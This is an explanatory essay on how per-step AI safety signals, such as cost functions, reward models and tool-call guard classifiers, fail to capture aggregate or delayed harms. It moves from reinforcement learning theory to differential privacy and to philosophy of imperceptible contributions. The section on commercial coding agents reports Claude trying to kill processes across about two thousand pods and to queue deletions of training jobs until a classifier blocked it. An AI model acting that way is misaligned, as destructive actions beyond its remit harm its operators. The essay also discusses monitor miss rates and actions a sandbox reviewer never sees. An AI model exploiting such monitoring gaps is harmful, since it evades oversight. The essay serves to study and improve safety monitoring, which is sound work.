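# Harms that exist only in aggregate or after long delay, and safety signals that score one step at a time

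## What a per-step safety signal is

A per-step safety signal is a number or verdict on how unsafe a single step of an AI agent's behaviour is. A step might be one action or one reply. An AI agent here is a program that chooses actions to carry out a task. It may steer a robot, or it may be a language model that runs commands, edits files and sends messages by calling software tools. Developers use per-step signals during training, where a bad score makes the agent less likely to act the same way again, and during use, where a bad score can block an action before it runs.

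A signal that scores one step at a time is poorly suited to two kinds of harm. Aggregate harm depends on many actions or agents together and may not be visible in any one of them, as when thousands of ordinary catches cause a fishery to collapse. Delayed harm occurs long after the action that caused it. For example, cancer can appear decades after exposure to asbestos. Whether a per-step signal can account for either kind depends on what goes into the score and how the agent learns from it.

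### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces its parts with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's current temperature, say 65°F. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which gives the next state. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken, and the next state. The *reward* is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. Training changes only the policy, because the thermostat can't control the physics of the room. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. After many attempts, it turns the heater on when the room is cold.

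Each attempt is an *episode*, and the whole sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. What training tries to raise is the *discounted return* of the episode, not the reward of the moment:

G = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … + γ^(T−1) r(T−1)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, which depends on the state and the action at that step, and T is the number of steps in the episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of the same reward now, and one 1,000 steps away has less than 0.01%. Discounting is therefore one reason late harms can have almost no effect on the return. The best policy is the one with the highest average return.

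The agent learns from reward only through that sum. Each term depends on a single state and a single action, and no term covers anything that happens after the episode ends.

### A cost beside the reward

A reward for doing a task need not include anything about safety. A designer can subtract a penalty for accidents from it, but then has to decide how much progress one accident is worth. Much research on safe reinforcement learning therefore uses a separate function, the safety cost c(s,a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. *ActSafe* (2024) gives the example of a robot travelling to a destination, where the reward is the negative of the remaining distance and each collision has a cost of 1. In *Safety Modulation* (2025), the cost of a step lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when a safety violation occurs. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for such agents, allows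 larger costs and pairs them with a threshold d. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost, discounted in the same way as reward, at or below d. Researchers call this set-up a constrained Markov decision process.

Collisions suit this treatment well. A collision happens at one moment, a sensor can detect it then, and two collisions are roughly twice as bad as one. The cost function can therefore score each step without information about past or future steps.

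### Reward models and guard models

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents that run on language models face the full reinforcement learning problem, because they receive observations and feedback, they act, and their actions have delayed consequences. The classic method of training a language model on human preferences reduces that problem to one step. As Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make a complete episode. The reply does not determine the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting because there are no later rewards to discount.

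The reward in this method comes from a *reward model*. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, label the better one in each pair, and train a model to give it the higher score. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, training minimises −log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The trained model can then score replies that no person has read.

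*Safe RLHF* (2023) carried the separate safety cost over to this setting. It trains a cost model for harmfulness alongside the reward model for helpfulness. The cost is zero at every token (the word fragments that a language model produces one after another) except the last, which carries the score of the entire reply. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes out the resulting objective, which is to maximise expected reward, with a penalty for straying far from the original model, while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit τ. This expectation is an average over prompts and replies, so a million replies with an average cost just under τ satisfy the limit just as one such reply does, regardless of their total cost.

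Developers can also score smaller pieces. A process reward model marks each step in a chain of written reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. Lambert cautions that the label indicates whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. This caution applies well beyond mathematics.

A *guard model* has a different job. It is a second model that checks what an agent receives or produces and returns a safety verdict, and it can do so without changing the agent at all. *AgentDoG* (2026) notes that well-known guards such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard were designed mainly to classify the final message of a conversation. For agents that use tools, the natural unit is the tool call. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define the task as a function

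y(t) = f(a(t), H(t), u, 𝒯)

where a(t) is the action that the agent proposes at step t, H(t) is the history of earlier actions and their results, u is the user's request and 𝒯 is the description of the available tools. The output y(t) is one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. *SafeHarness* (2026) turns a similar three-way verdict into a number, with 0.15 for safe, 0.55 for uncertain and 0.85 for unsafe. Its checker works from the tool call, up to 500 characters about the task and, where a record of earlier reasoning exists, the last five steps.

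A per-step signal can use evidence from several steps. A guard with a long history in its input could in principle detect a slow build-up. But its label still applies to only one proposed action, and a guard whose input covers five steps can't detect a build-up that takes fifty.

Commercial coding agents already work this way. In August 2026, Anthropic made a per-action classifier the default in its agent Claude Code for most subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains that actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on every other action, and only the actions it flags get a slower check with written reasoning. In tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000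 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The system keeps one running tally, which counts refusals but not allowed actions, and hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

OpenAI's counterpart checks even fewer actions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that approves or denies only actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area where OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally works. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. They warn that a model could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees.

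### Why developers score steps

Per-step signals are appealing largely because they give more frequent feedback. If an agent takes two hundred actions and receives one verdict at the end, the training algorithm has to determine which actions mattered, a problem called credit assignment. An outcome reward model works around this by copying the final verdict onto every token of an answer during training, though Lambert concedes that the result can be noisy. A per-step score ties feedback to a specific action. It can also help an agent after training. Mou and colleagues passed their guard's verdicts and reasons back to the agent, whereas an earlier system would have ended the task. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and completion of legitimate tasks rose by about 10% under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

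A per-step signal can flag a harmful action before it runs, while a verdict on a finished run comes too late to stop a database from being deleted. Anthropic reports that during a long internal session Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. On two sets of simulated attacks, the guard cut the average success rate by 77.3% relative to no guard, and the agents' usefulness on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points.

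Human reviewers are a weak alternative at this pace. Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into the approval requests sent to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The case for automatic step scores is strong when dangers are sudden and recognisable.

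Step labels can be cheap, but good ones are not always easy to get. A labeller who judges one action does not have to wait for its consequences, and a language model can often do the judging instead. Lambert recommends trying such AI feedback first, though its errors tend to be systematic. Whole runs are slower to judge. For its benchmark of 500 agent runs, *AgentDoG* first took verdicts from four language models, but they disagreed on 227 of the runs, and two researchers then had to examine each of those independently. Yet Zheng and colleagues found good step labels scarce as well, because real unsafe actions are rare and handwritten examples are expensive. They instead generated data with a program that plans a scenario with one unsafe action at a known point, plays it out, and then replays it from just before that point with a safe action in its place. The guard learns from pairs of runs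 that are identical up to that point.

The program discards any plan that lacks a unique unsafe action, so the training data contain no scenario in which many acceptable actions together cause harm. *AgentDoG* makes a similar assumption by defining a whole run as unsafe if and only if at least one of its steps is unsafe. This rule is sensible for the kinds of harm these projects target, such as leaked passwords and hijacked instructions, but it also makes any run composed entirely of safe steps safe by definition.

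### The lake

A small invented example shows where that rule fails. A lake holds a *stock* of pollutant, x, which is the quantity that has accumulated so far. The stock starts at 0. Each day 2% of it washes out or breaks down, and the day's runoff, the *flow*, comes in:

x(t+1) = 0.98 x(t) + total daily runoff

The lake turns toxic at a *threshold* of 1,000 units. Identical AI agents run the 25 farms around it, one agent per farm, and each farm releases 1 unit a day.

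One farm on its own would never harm the lake. Its pollution stops building up at 50 units, a twentieth of the threshold, because the daily loss of 2% then equals the one unit added each day. With all 25 farms, the stock climbs towards 1,250 units, and after t days it is 1,250(1 − 0.98^t). It reaches about 997 units on day 79 and about 1,002 on day 80, when the lake becomes toxic.

No single day's runoff looks harmful. Each release is a thousandth of the toxic level, and the releases are the same size on day 80 as on day 1. The daily rise in the stock wouldn't raise an alarm either, because it shrinks throughout, from 25 units on the first day to about 5 on the day the lake turns toxic. A guard that checked each release separately would pass all 2,000 of them. If a run counts as unsafe only when at least one of its steps is unsafe, the guard would also rate the whole eighty days as safe.

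All 25 farms contributed equally to the harm, but none could have caused it alone, so a score for one agent's action has to reflect what the other 24 are doing. A score that also took the lake's level into account could flag day 80, but by then 1,975 of the 2,000 releases would already have gone in unflagged. If the agents train in thirty-day episodes, scoring stops before the harm appears, with the stock at about 568 units, and all 25 agents finish with a clean record.

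## When a harm can be written as a sum of step scores

The guard in the lake example checks for an unsafe release, but no single release is unsafe. A designer might instead assign a small penalty to every release and add them up. This works only for harms that can be written as a sum of step scores.

A harm function assigns an amount of harm H to a whole trajectory. The harm is *additive* if a single cost function c gives the right total for every trajectory:

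H = c(s(0), a(0), s(1)) + c(s(1), a(1), s(2)) + … + c(s(T−1), a(T−1), s(T))

Each score in the sum depends on one transition, so a transition gets the same score wherever it occurs and whatever else happens in the run. Collisions can be scored this way. Drink-driving, an example from *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), cannot, at least if the state leaves out what the driver has drunk. Drinking and walking home, staying sober and driving home, and staying sober and walking home are all harmless, so the scores for each must sum to zero. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third leaves the score for drinking plus the score for driving. That total must therefore also be zero, which wrongly marks drinking and then driving home as harmless.

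Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out which preferences over trajectories a sum can represent. Beyond the usual requirements of rational choice, the preferences must meet one condition, which the paper also calls additivity. Roughly, replacing one past with another that ends in the same state must not change how much is at stake in what follows. A planner can then settle each part of a trajectory without looking at the rest, whereas planning the journey home requires knowing about the drinks.

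### Five conditions on preferences

A plain sum leaves out discounting. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general result. The hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that maximising the expected sum of a reward can capture any goal. The paper starts from a designer's preferences instead of numbers. The designer compares lotteries over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. For example, a lottery might include a 1% chance of a history with a crash in it. Where only harm matters, the designer prefers the less harmful history.

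Four of their conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
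- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions hold if and only if some utility function u ranks lotteries correctly and gives each lottery the average utility of its histories. At this point u can be any function of the whole history, so the drink-driving example poses no difficulty yet.

The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, brings in the steps. Take two histories A and B and put the same transition t in front of both. The preference between the longer histories must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. All five conditions together are equivalent to the existence of a step reward r and a discount γ such that

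u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t·h is history h with t in front of it, and the empty history has utility 0. For three transitions this gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂) r(t₃). If γ is 1 throughout, the result is a plain sum, and an additive harm is the case r = −c. If γ is a constant below 1, it is the discounted return of reinforcement learning.

Drink-driving breaks the fifth condition. A sober person may prefer driving home to walking because driving is quicker, and that preference should reverse after several drinks. A multiplier between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference but can't reverse it.

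The older four conditions also exclude some goals. Completeness requires a designer to rank every pair of outcomes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that this excludes goals with values that cannot be compared on one scale. Bowling and colleagues show that independence excludes the constrained problems common in safe reinforcement learning. Suppose expected cost may not exceed 1. Plan A earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and plan B earns 2 at a cost of 2. A is better because B breaks the cap. Now let a coin toss decide whether the agent carries out its plan or does nothing, at no reward and no cost. Plan B's expected cost falls to 1, which is allowed, and its expected reward of 1 beats A's 0.5, so B is now better. A cap on an additive cost therefore cannot itself be written as a sum of step scores.

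In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied whether step rewards can express tasks defined by behaviour. One of their tasks is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No reward based on position and action can rank those four above all others. They also sampled random tasks in small environments and, in nearly every setting they tried, found some that no step reward could express. A designer with a complete model of a finite environment can use the paper's algorithm to determine in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and, if it does, to construct it.

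### A step score for any harm

There is a way round all this, and Bowling and colleagues mention it almost in passing. Given any utility over histories, define the score of a new transition t after history h as the change it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history with t added at the end. The scores add up to the utility of the complete history, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Under this scoring, driving gets a penalty if the history contains drinking and none otherwise.

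The score at each step may depend on the entire history h, and a scorer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The practical question about a harm is therefore what information and computation the scorer would need to penalize it step by step.

The scorer may see more than the agent does. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes the environment separately and sends the agent a reward. But the agent still has to recognise when an action is dangerous. If two situations look identical to it and only one brings a penalty, the agent can at best learn what works best on average across the two. State augmentation, which adds a running record to the agent's observations, can solve this problem.

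### What a step score can lack

Many harms can be scored step by step only with information about the past. Suppose the damage from a pollutant grows with the square of the total dose. The first unit adds 1 to the damage and the tenth adds 19, so identical releases need different scores. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no choice of step reward avoids this. If two step rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the return from one is the return from the other multiplied by a constant and shifted by a constant. Multiplying and shifting a total by constants can't square it. But if the state includes the running total, the increase in damage is easy to calculate.

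The past can matter even when every objective is a discounted sum of step scores. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 and working forever 3.00. Playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent reasons the same way tomorrow, it will play for another day, and it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. An agent that trades quick benefits against lasting harms could fail in the same way. Pitis's remedy is to keep one extra number for each objective that tracks how its weight has changed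 since the start.

When a harm depends on earlier steps, adding information about those steps to the state lets the harm be written as a sum of step scores. Often one added number is enough, but in bad cases the state has to hold the entire history.

Scoring other harms requires information about what other agents are doing. A richer state helps here too, if someone measures the agents' combined effect and shares the measurement while it is still current. This depends on institutions as much as on algorithms, since the agents may belong to rival firms. Even then, the history-difference score gives one number for all the agents' joint action, and someone has to divide it among them.

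A record of the past is not enough to score a harm that depends on the future. If the harm arrives before the episode ends, a penalty at that moment may be perfectly additive, leaving only the problem of credit assignment. If it arrives later, or if the developer wants to block the action beforehand, the scorer needs a forecast. Skalse and Abate study a related class of instructions about what must remain possible, such as that the agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. They proved that for each environment with known dynamics, some ordinary step reward ranks policies correctly, but that no single reward does so in every environment, except in trivial cases. Adding a forecast to the state therefore lets step scores capture this sort of harm only to the extent that the forecast is right.

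Loss of variety is different again, because it is a property of a population. Suppose a million people ask a language model for a short story plot, and plots A and B are equally good. Under the independence axiom, a model that always offers A, a model that always offers B and a model that picks between them at random all have the same utility, because the utility of a mixture is an average. Preferring the random model for its variety therefore violates the axiom. Adding detail to the state of a single conversation won't help, because no single conversation has anything wrong with it. The designer has to treat all million conversations as one long history that records the plots offered so far. Variety is then a function of that history and a step score exists again, but the score for one person's plot depends on what the model told everyone else.

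### A gas mask, a revealing count and the lake

A second example from Dong and colleagues concerns a gas mask that fails after five minutes in the gas. If an agent acts once a second and its state contains only its position, the 301st second in the gas looks the same as the first. A cost of zero then misses the failure, and any positive cost penalises a short, harmless visit. Adding a count of seconds of exposure to the state solves this, because the cost can be 0 until the count reaches 300 and 1 if the agent then stays another second.

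That makes the harm additive, but credit assignment is still a problem because the only penalty comes at the final, violating step. Dong and colleagues train a model to spread such a penalty over the earlier steps. A designer could instead give every second a penalty of 1/300. The feedback would come sooner and the total would be correct at five minutes, but this method would score four safe minutes as four-fifths of a failure.

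Facts that identify a person only in combination are harder to score. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The count seems harmless because it isn't about anyone in particular. But if it rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can infer that she is pregnant. The *mosaic theory* in American surveillance law similarly holds that many police observations, each lawful alone, can together reveal so much about someone's life that they amount to a search.

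A log of earlier counts would help the scorer but would not be enough, because the starting date comes from the personnel office. The scorer would also need a record of what others have disclosed. Even then, a count that reveals nothing today may become revealing when combined with something published next year. The history-difference score would also assign the entire harm to the last disclosure, even if the earlier ones contributed just as much.

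The lake is easier to score, even though its toxicity depends on eighty days of releases from 25 farms, because one measurement, the level of the stock, sums up both past releases and those of the other farms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that when only the start and end states matter, utility is the change in some function of the state, which they call a potential. If the potential counts only toxicity, the 25 farms jointly score 0 through day 79 and incur the whole harm on day 80. If the potential is the stock itself, each day's score is that day's rise in the stock.

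However, the level doesn't determine what happens later. If six of the farms close on day 30, the stock levels off at 950 and the lake never turns toxic. A thirty-day training episode is identical whether or not they close afterwards.

### Charging for privacy by the query

Differential privacy makes a harm of the mosaic kind chargeable one query at a time, by changing what counts as the harm. A system that answers questions about a database adds random noise to each answer. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

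P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. Because one person changes a count by at most 1, Steinke's recipe adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is 10 here. This gives each count a typical error of about 14. The difference between two such counts has a typical error of 20, which is far too large for the employer to notice one pregnancy.

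The ε values of separate answers add up because ε is a logarithm. If the noise in each answer is independent, the probability ratios multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). This rule is called *basic composition*. One hundred queries at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10, which is a very weak guarantee because the full set of answers could be about 22,000 times as likely with a person's record as without it.

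Steinke shows that basic composition can't be improved in general if the guarantee must cover every possible outcome. But the worst outcomes are extraordinarily rare. In Steinke's example, reaching the maximum ratio requires the noise to be positive in every answer, which for 100 answers has a probability of 2^−100. *Advanced composition* accepts a small extra failure probability δ′ in return for a smaller total. For k queries with δ = 0, the version that Kairouz and colleagues quote from earlier work is

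kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^−5, the two terms are 1.05 and 4.80, so the total is about 5.85 instead of 10. The ratio bound falls from about 22,000 to about 350. Kairouz and colleagues later found the exact limit. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) surveys later work that reduces the total further when the mechanisms have additional guarantees.

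The smaller total is somewhat less simple to compute, because under the advanced formula the amount each query adds depends on how many came before it. The hundredth query adds only about 0.035. For up to 28 queries at these settings, the plain sum is lower. An accountant who wants the better bound has to count the queries, which again requires a richer state.

This rests on strong assumptions. Every answer must come from a differentially private mechanism with fresh, independent noise, the designer must know how far one person's record can move the true answer, and analysts must never have access to the raw data. Under these assumptions, the theorems hold even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Dwork (2011), one of the inventors of differential privacy, describes it as a promise that taking part in a study will not affect you, whatever other information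 is or becomes available. The scorer can therefore ignore other publishers and future disclosures when it scores an answer, because the score already allows for the worst that could be done by combining that answer with other information.

Staying within the allowance reduces accuracy. Keeping 100 counts within a total of ε = 1 under basic composition requires adding noise of scale 100 to each, which gives a typical error of about 141. The theory also doesn't determine where the cap should be. Steinke likens it to a monetary budget, which the designer must divide by deciding which uses of the data matter most. Even so, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

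The additive quantity here is a bound on how much the answers can reveal about one person. It doesn't measure whether anyone actually learns of the pregnancy or what they do about it. A regulator could similarly count each unit of pollutant in the lake as harm and charge for each release. The charges would correctly track the total amount of pollutant, but the regulator would also charge a lone farm that would never make the lake toxic.

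## Whether contributions too small to notice do harm

A regulator who charges every farm for every unit assumes that each unit does some harm. A farmer could object that one unit is a thousandth of the toxic level and nobody would be better off without it. Real polluters make the same argument to courts and regulators. Philosophers have debated this argument since the 1970s, mostly using invented cases in which each contribution is too small for its victims to feel.

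### Beans, switches and a dial

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells Jonathan Glover's 1975 story in which a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later they have qualms, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. All the beans disappear again, but nobody can tell a lunch of 100 beans from a lunch of 99, and each bandit leaves believing that he has harmed no one. Glover's answer, as given in Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is that a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable one, not as zero, so the 100 beans each bandit took add up to one lunch.

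In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any one turn, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these people the Harmless Torturers and thinks it absurd to conclude that they do nothing wrong.

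Warren Quinn's self-torturer (1990) shows that the problem can arise with only one person. A man wears a device that passes a current through his body, controlled by a dial numbered 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up one notch in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so the money seems worth taking every time. He ends up with $10 million and in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. A per-step signal that compared each setting only with the previous one would score all thousand turns as acceptable.

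### The argument and its premises

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls the farmer's defence the inefficacy argument. For one of the Harmless Torturers it goes as follows:

1. An act can be wrong because of its effects only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Nobody's pain is worse unless they could notice the difference.
3. Nobody could notice the difference that this press of the button makes.
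4. So this press is not wrong because of its effects.
5. The same is true of the other 999 presses, so none of them is wrong because of its effects.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Parfit denies that a change in pain has to be noticeable to count. Suppose a thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared equally among a thousand men suffering from thirst. A hundred people have already contributed, so each man will get a tenth of a pint, and he won't notice an extra thousandth. If what he can't notice can't help him, his thirst is at least as bad after 101 contributions as after 100, after 102 as after 101, and so on up to 1,000. If "at least as bad as" is transitive, as it seems to be, a whole pint would relieve his thirst no better than a tenth of a pint.

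Since that is plainly false, either pain can change by unnoticeable amounts or "at least as bad as" is not transitive. Parfit thinks pain can change this way, because people make small mistakes about their own experiences. A man might mind his thirst slightly less without realising it. Someone who gives up transitivity instead still has to admit that many acts can together make pain much worse even though none makes it worse alone, so the argument that every contributor is innocent fails either way.

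### One order for every 25 sales

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that there are unnoticeable increases in pain. Kagan argues that many acts cannot together make a difference that matters unless at least one of them makes such a difference on its own.

Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Suppose customers buy 67 chickens today. The butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if one customer had stayed at home. That is true even of the fiftieth customer, because the next one would then have completed the second crate. If the day's total is exactly 50, on the other hand, each of the 50 customers can truthfully say that the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer without them. What matters is the day's total, not anyone's place in the queue. A customer who knows nothing about the total has a 1 in 25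 chance that it will be a multiple of 25. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore

(1/25) × 25 chickens + (24/25) × 0 chickens = 1 chicken

A butcher who reorders after every T sales gives each customer a 1 in T chance of adding T chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken equals the average effect per sale, whatever the size of the crate. Kagan also accepts that someone who knew for certain that exactly 66 others would buy a chicken today could buy the 67th without adding to the harm.

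Kagan argues that pain has thresholds too. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain, and with a thousand on he says he is, so his answer must change somewhere in between. Because his answer is a spontaneous report of how he feels, his feeling must change at that point as well. The change may be so small that he reports mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. He may miss it when he compares two neighbouring settings directly, and detect it only when he compares each with no current. A torturer who doesn't know which presses matter is then in the same position as the customer. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) similarly argues that either many acts each make a small difference or a few acts trigger large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

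### Buffers

The 1 in 25 depends on the customer's ignorance, and Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people usually know more. In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the leftovers. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Because crossing that threshold adds 5,000 shirts, one more sale would add one shirt on average only if the chance of selling exactly 18,001 were 1 in 5,000. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 and fall outside their usual range one month in twenty, that chance is about 1 in 40 billion, and one purchase adds about a ten-millionth of a shirt on average.

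Budolfson thinks that every stage of the meat supply chain has some slack, such as unsold meat that goes to dog-food plants. In his view, even a little slack, if it is reliable, will almost certainly keep one customer's decision from affecting a farm.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. Budolfson specifies Richard's threshold and how many shirts he sells, but nobody has comparable information about chickens. This year's profits affect investment in the industry for years to come, and even industry experts couldn't say where the thresholds are. An expected effect far below the average may also be enough to make a purchase wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, it is wrong to buy one even if the purchase adds only a hundredth of a chicken to the expected number raised.

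Both sides accept that the expected effect depends on the evidence, so they disagree largely about facts. Hedden is persuasive about world markets, but concedes that Kagan's arithmetic fails if the thresholds tend to lie far from the actual level of activity, even when we don't know where they are. Hedden sees little sign of such a gap in farming, but engineers create one on purpose whenever they add a safety margin. Within a dependable margin, one more contribution has an expected effect close to zero until enough contributors have used the margin up.

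### Vague boundaries

Julia Nefsky had already questioned in 2011 whether there must be a threshold. Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch* that Nefsky finds two arguments in Kagan's reasoning and rejects both. The first is that if no single switch makes the pain worse, then a thousand switches don't either, which is absurd, so some switch must make it worse. But this is the sorites paradox, in which adding one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no heap can ever form. Not everyone concludes from the paradox that one particular grain creates the heap. The second argument relies on the change in the victim's answers. Nefsky asks why every difference in what he reports should reflect a difference in what he feels.

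Barnett offers an argument that avoids both problems. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each of its 10,000 steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Suppose one drop more or less never affects anyone's suffering. Everyone except the traveller on the bottom step could then move down a step without suffering more, while that traveller climbs to the top and gains almost a pint. Total suffering would fall, yet every step would still have one traveller and the same canteen as before. If the travellers are all alike, it is hard to see how anything has improved. Repeating the move 10,000 times would return everyone to where they started, supposedly after 10,000 improvements. It is better to conclude that a single drop can affect someone's suffering.

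Hedden reaches a similar result from the meaning of "exactly as painful as", which is a transitive relation, unlike "impossible to tell apart from". If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the thousandth would be exactly as painful as none. So at least one setting must differ in pain from the one before, even if the victim can never discover which. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, grants that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but defends its conclusion. He argues that three leading theories of vagueness all imply that every collective harm has a threshold.

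The dispute remains open. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* defends the possibility of harms with no sharp cutoff, where there may be no fact about whether one contribution played any causal role. Hedden's view also leaves a gap, because two outcomes may be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A series of steps between such outcomes could lead from good to terrible without any one step making things worse, and Hedden needs a special rule of choice to condemn those steps.

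### What contributors do together

Testing acts one at a time can miss a harm even when every effect is large. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed, neither shot makes a difference given the other. Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He holds responsible the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. He specifies the smallest group to exclude bystanders, since the victim would also have lived if both killers and an uninvolved person had acted differently.

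Parfit recommended appealing to sets of acts in the case of the Harmless Torturers partly because of a further case. One morning, only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would produce, and he presses his button. This has the same effect as one press on an ordinary day. Parfit was inclined to think the act wrong, but knew many people who disagreed. Those who disagree can still condemn the torturers on ordinary days if they object to what the group does.

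Four years later, in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups altogether. He argued that if the machines are already halfway up, it can't matter whether other torturers or a bolt of lightning put them there. Nor can anyone decide who belongs to the group without first asking whose acts have real effects, and that leads back to single acts. On his revised view, each of the two killers is to blame if he had reason to think that his shot would shorten the victim's life, or if he encouraged the other by agreeing to the plan. Parfit suggested that people who find it hard to take tiny effects seriously, such as a driver with a faulty exhaust, should imagine imposing the same total harm on one person.

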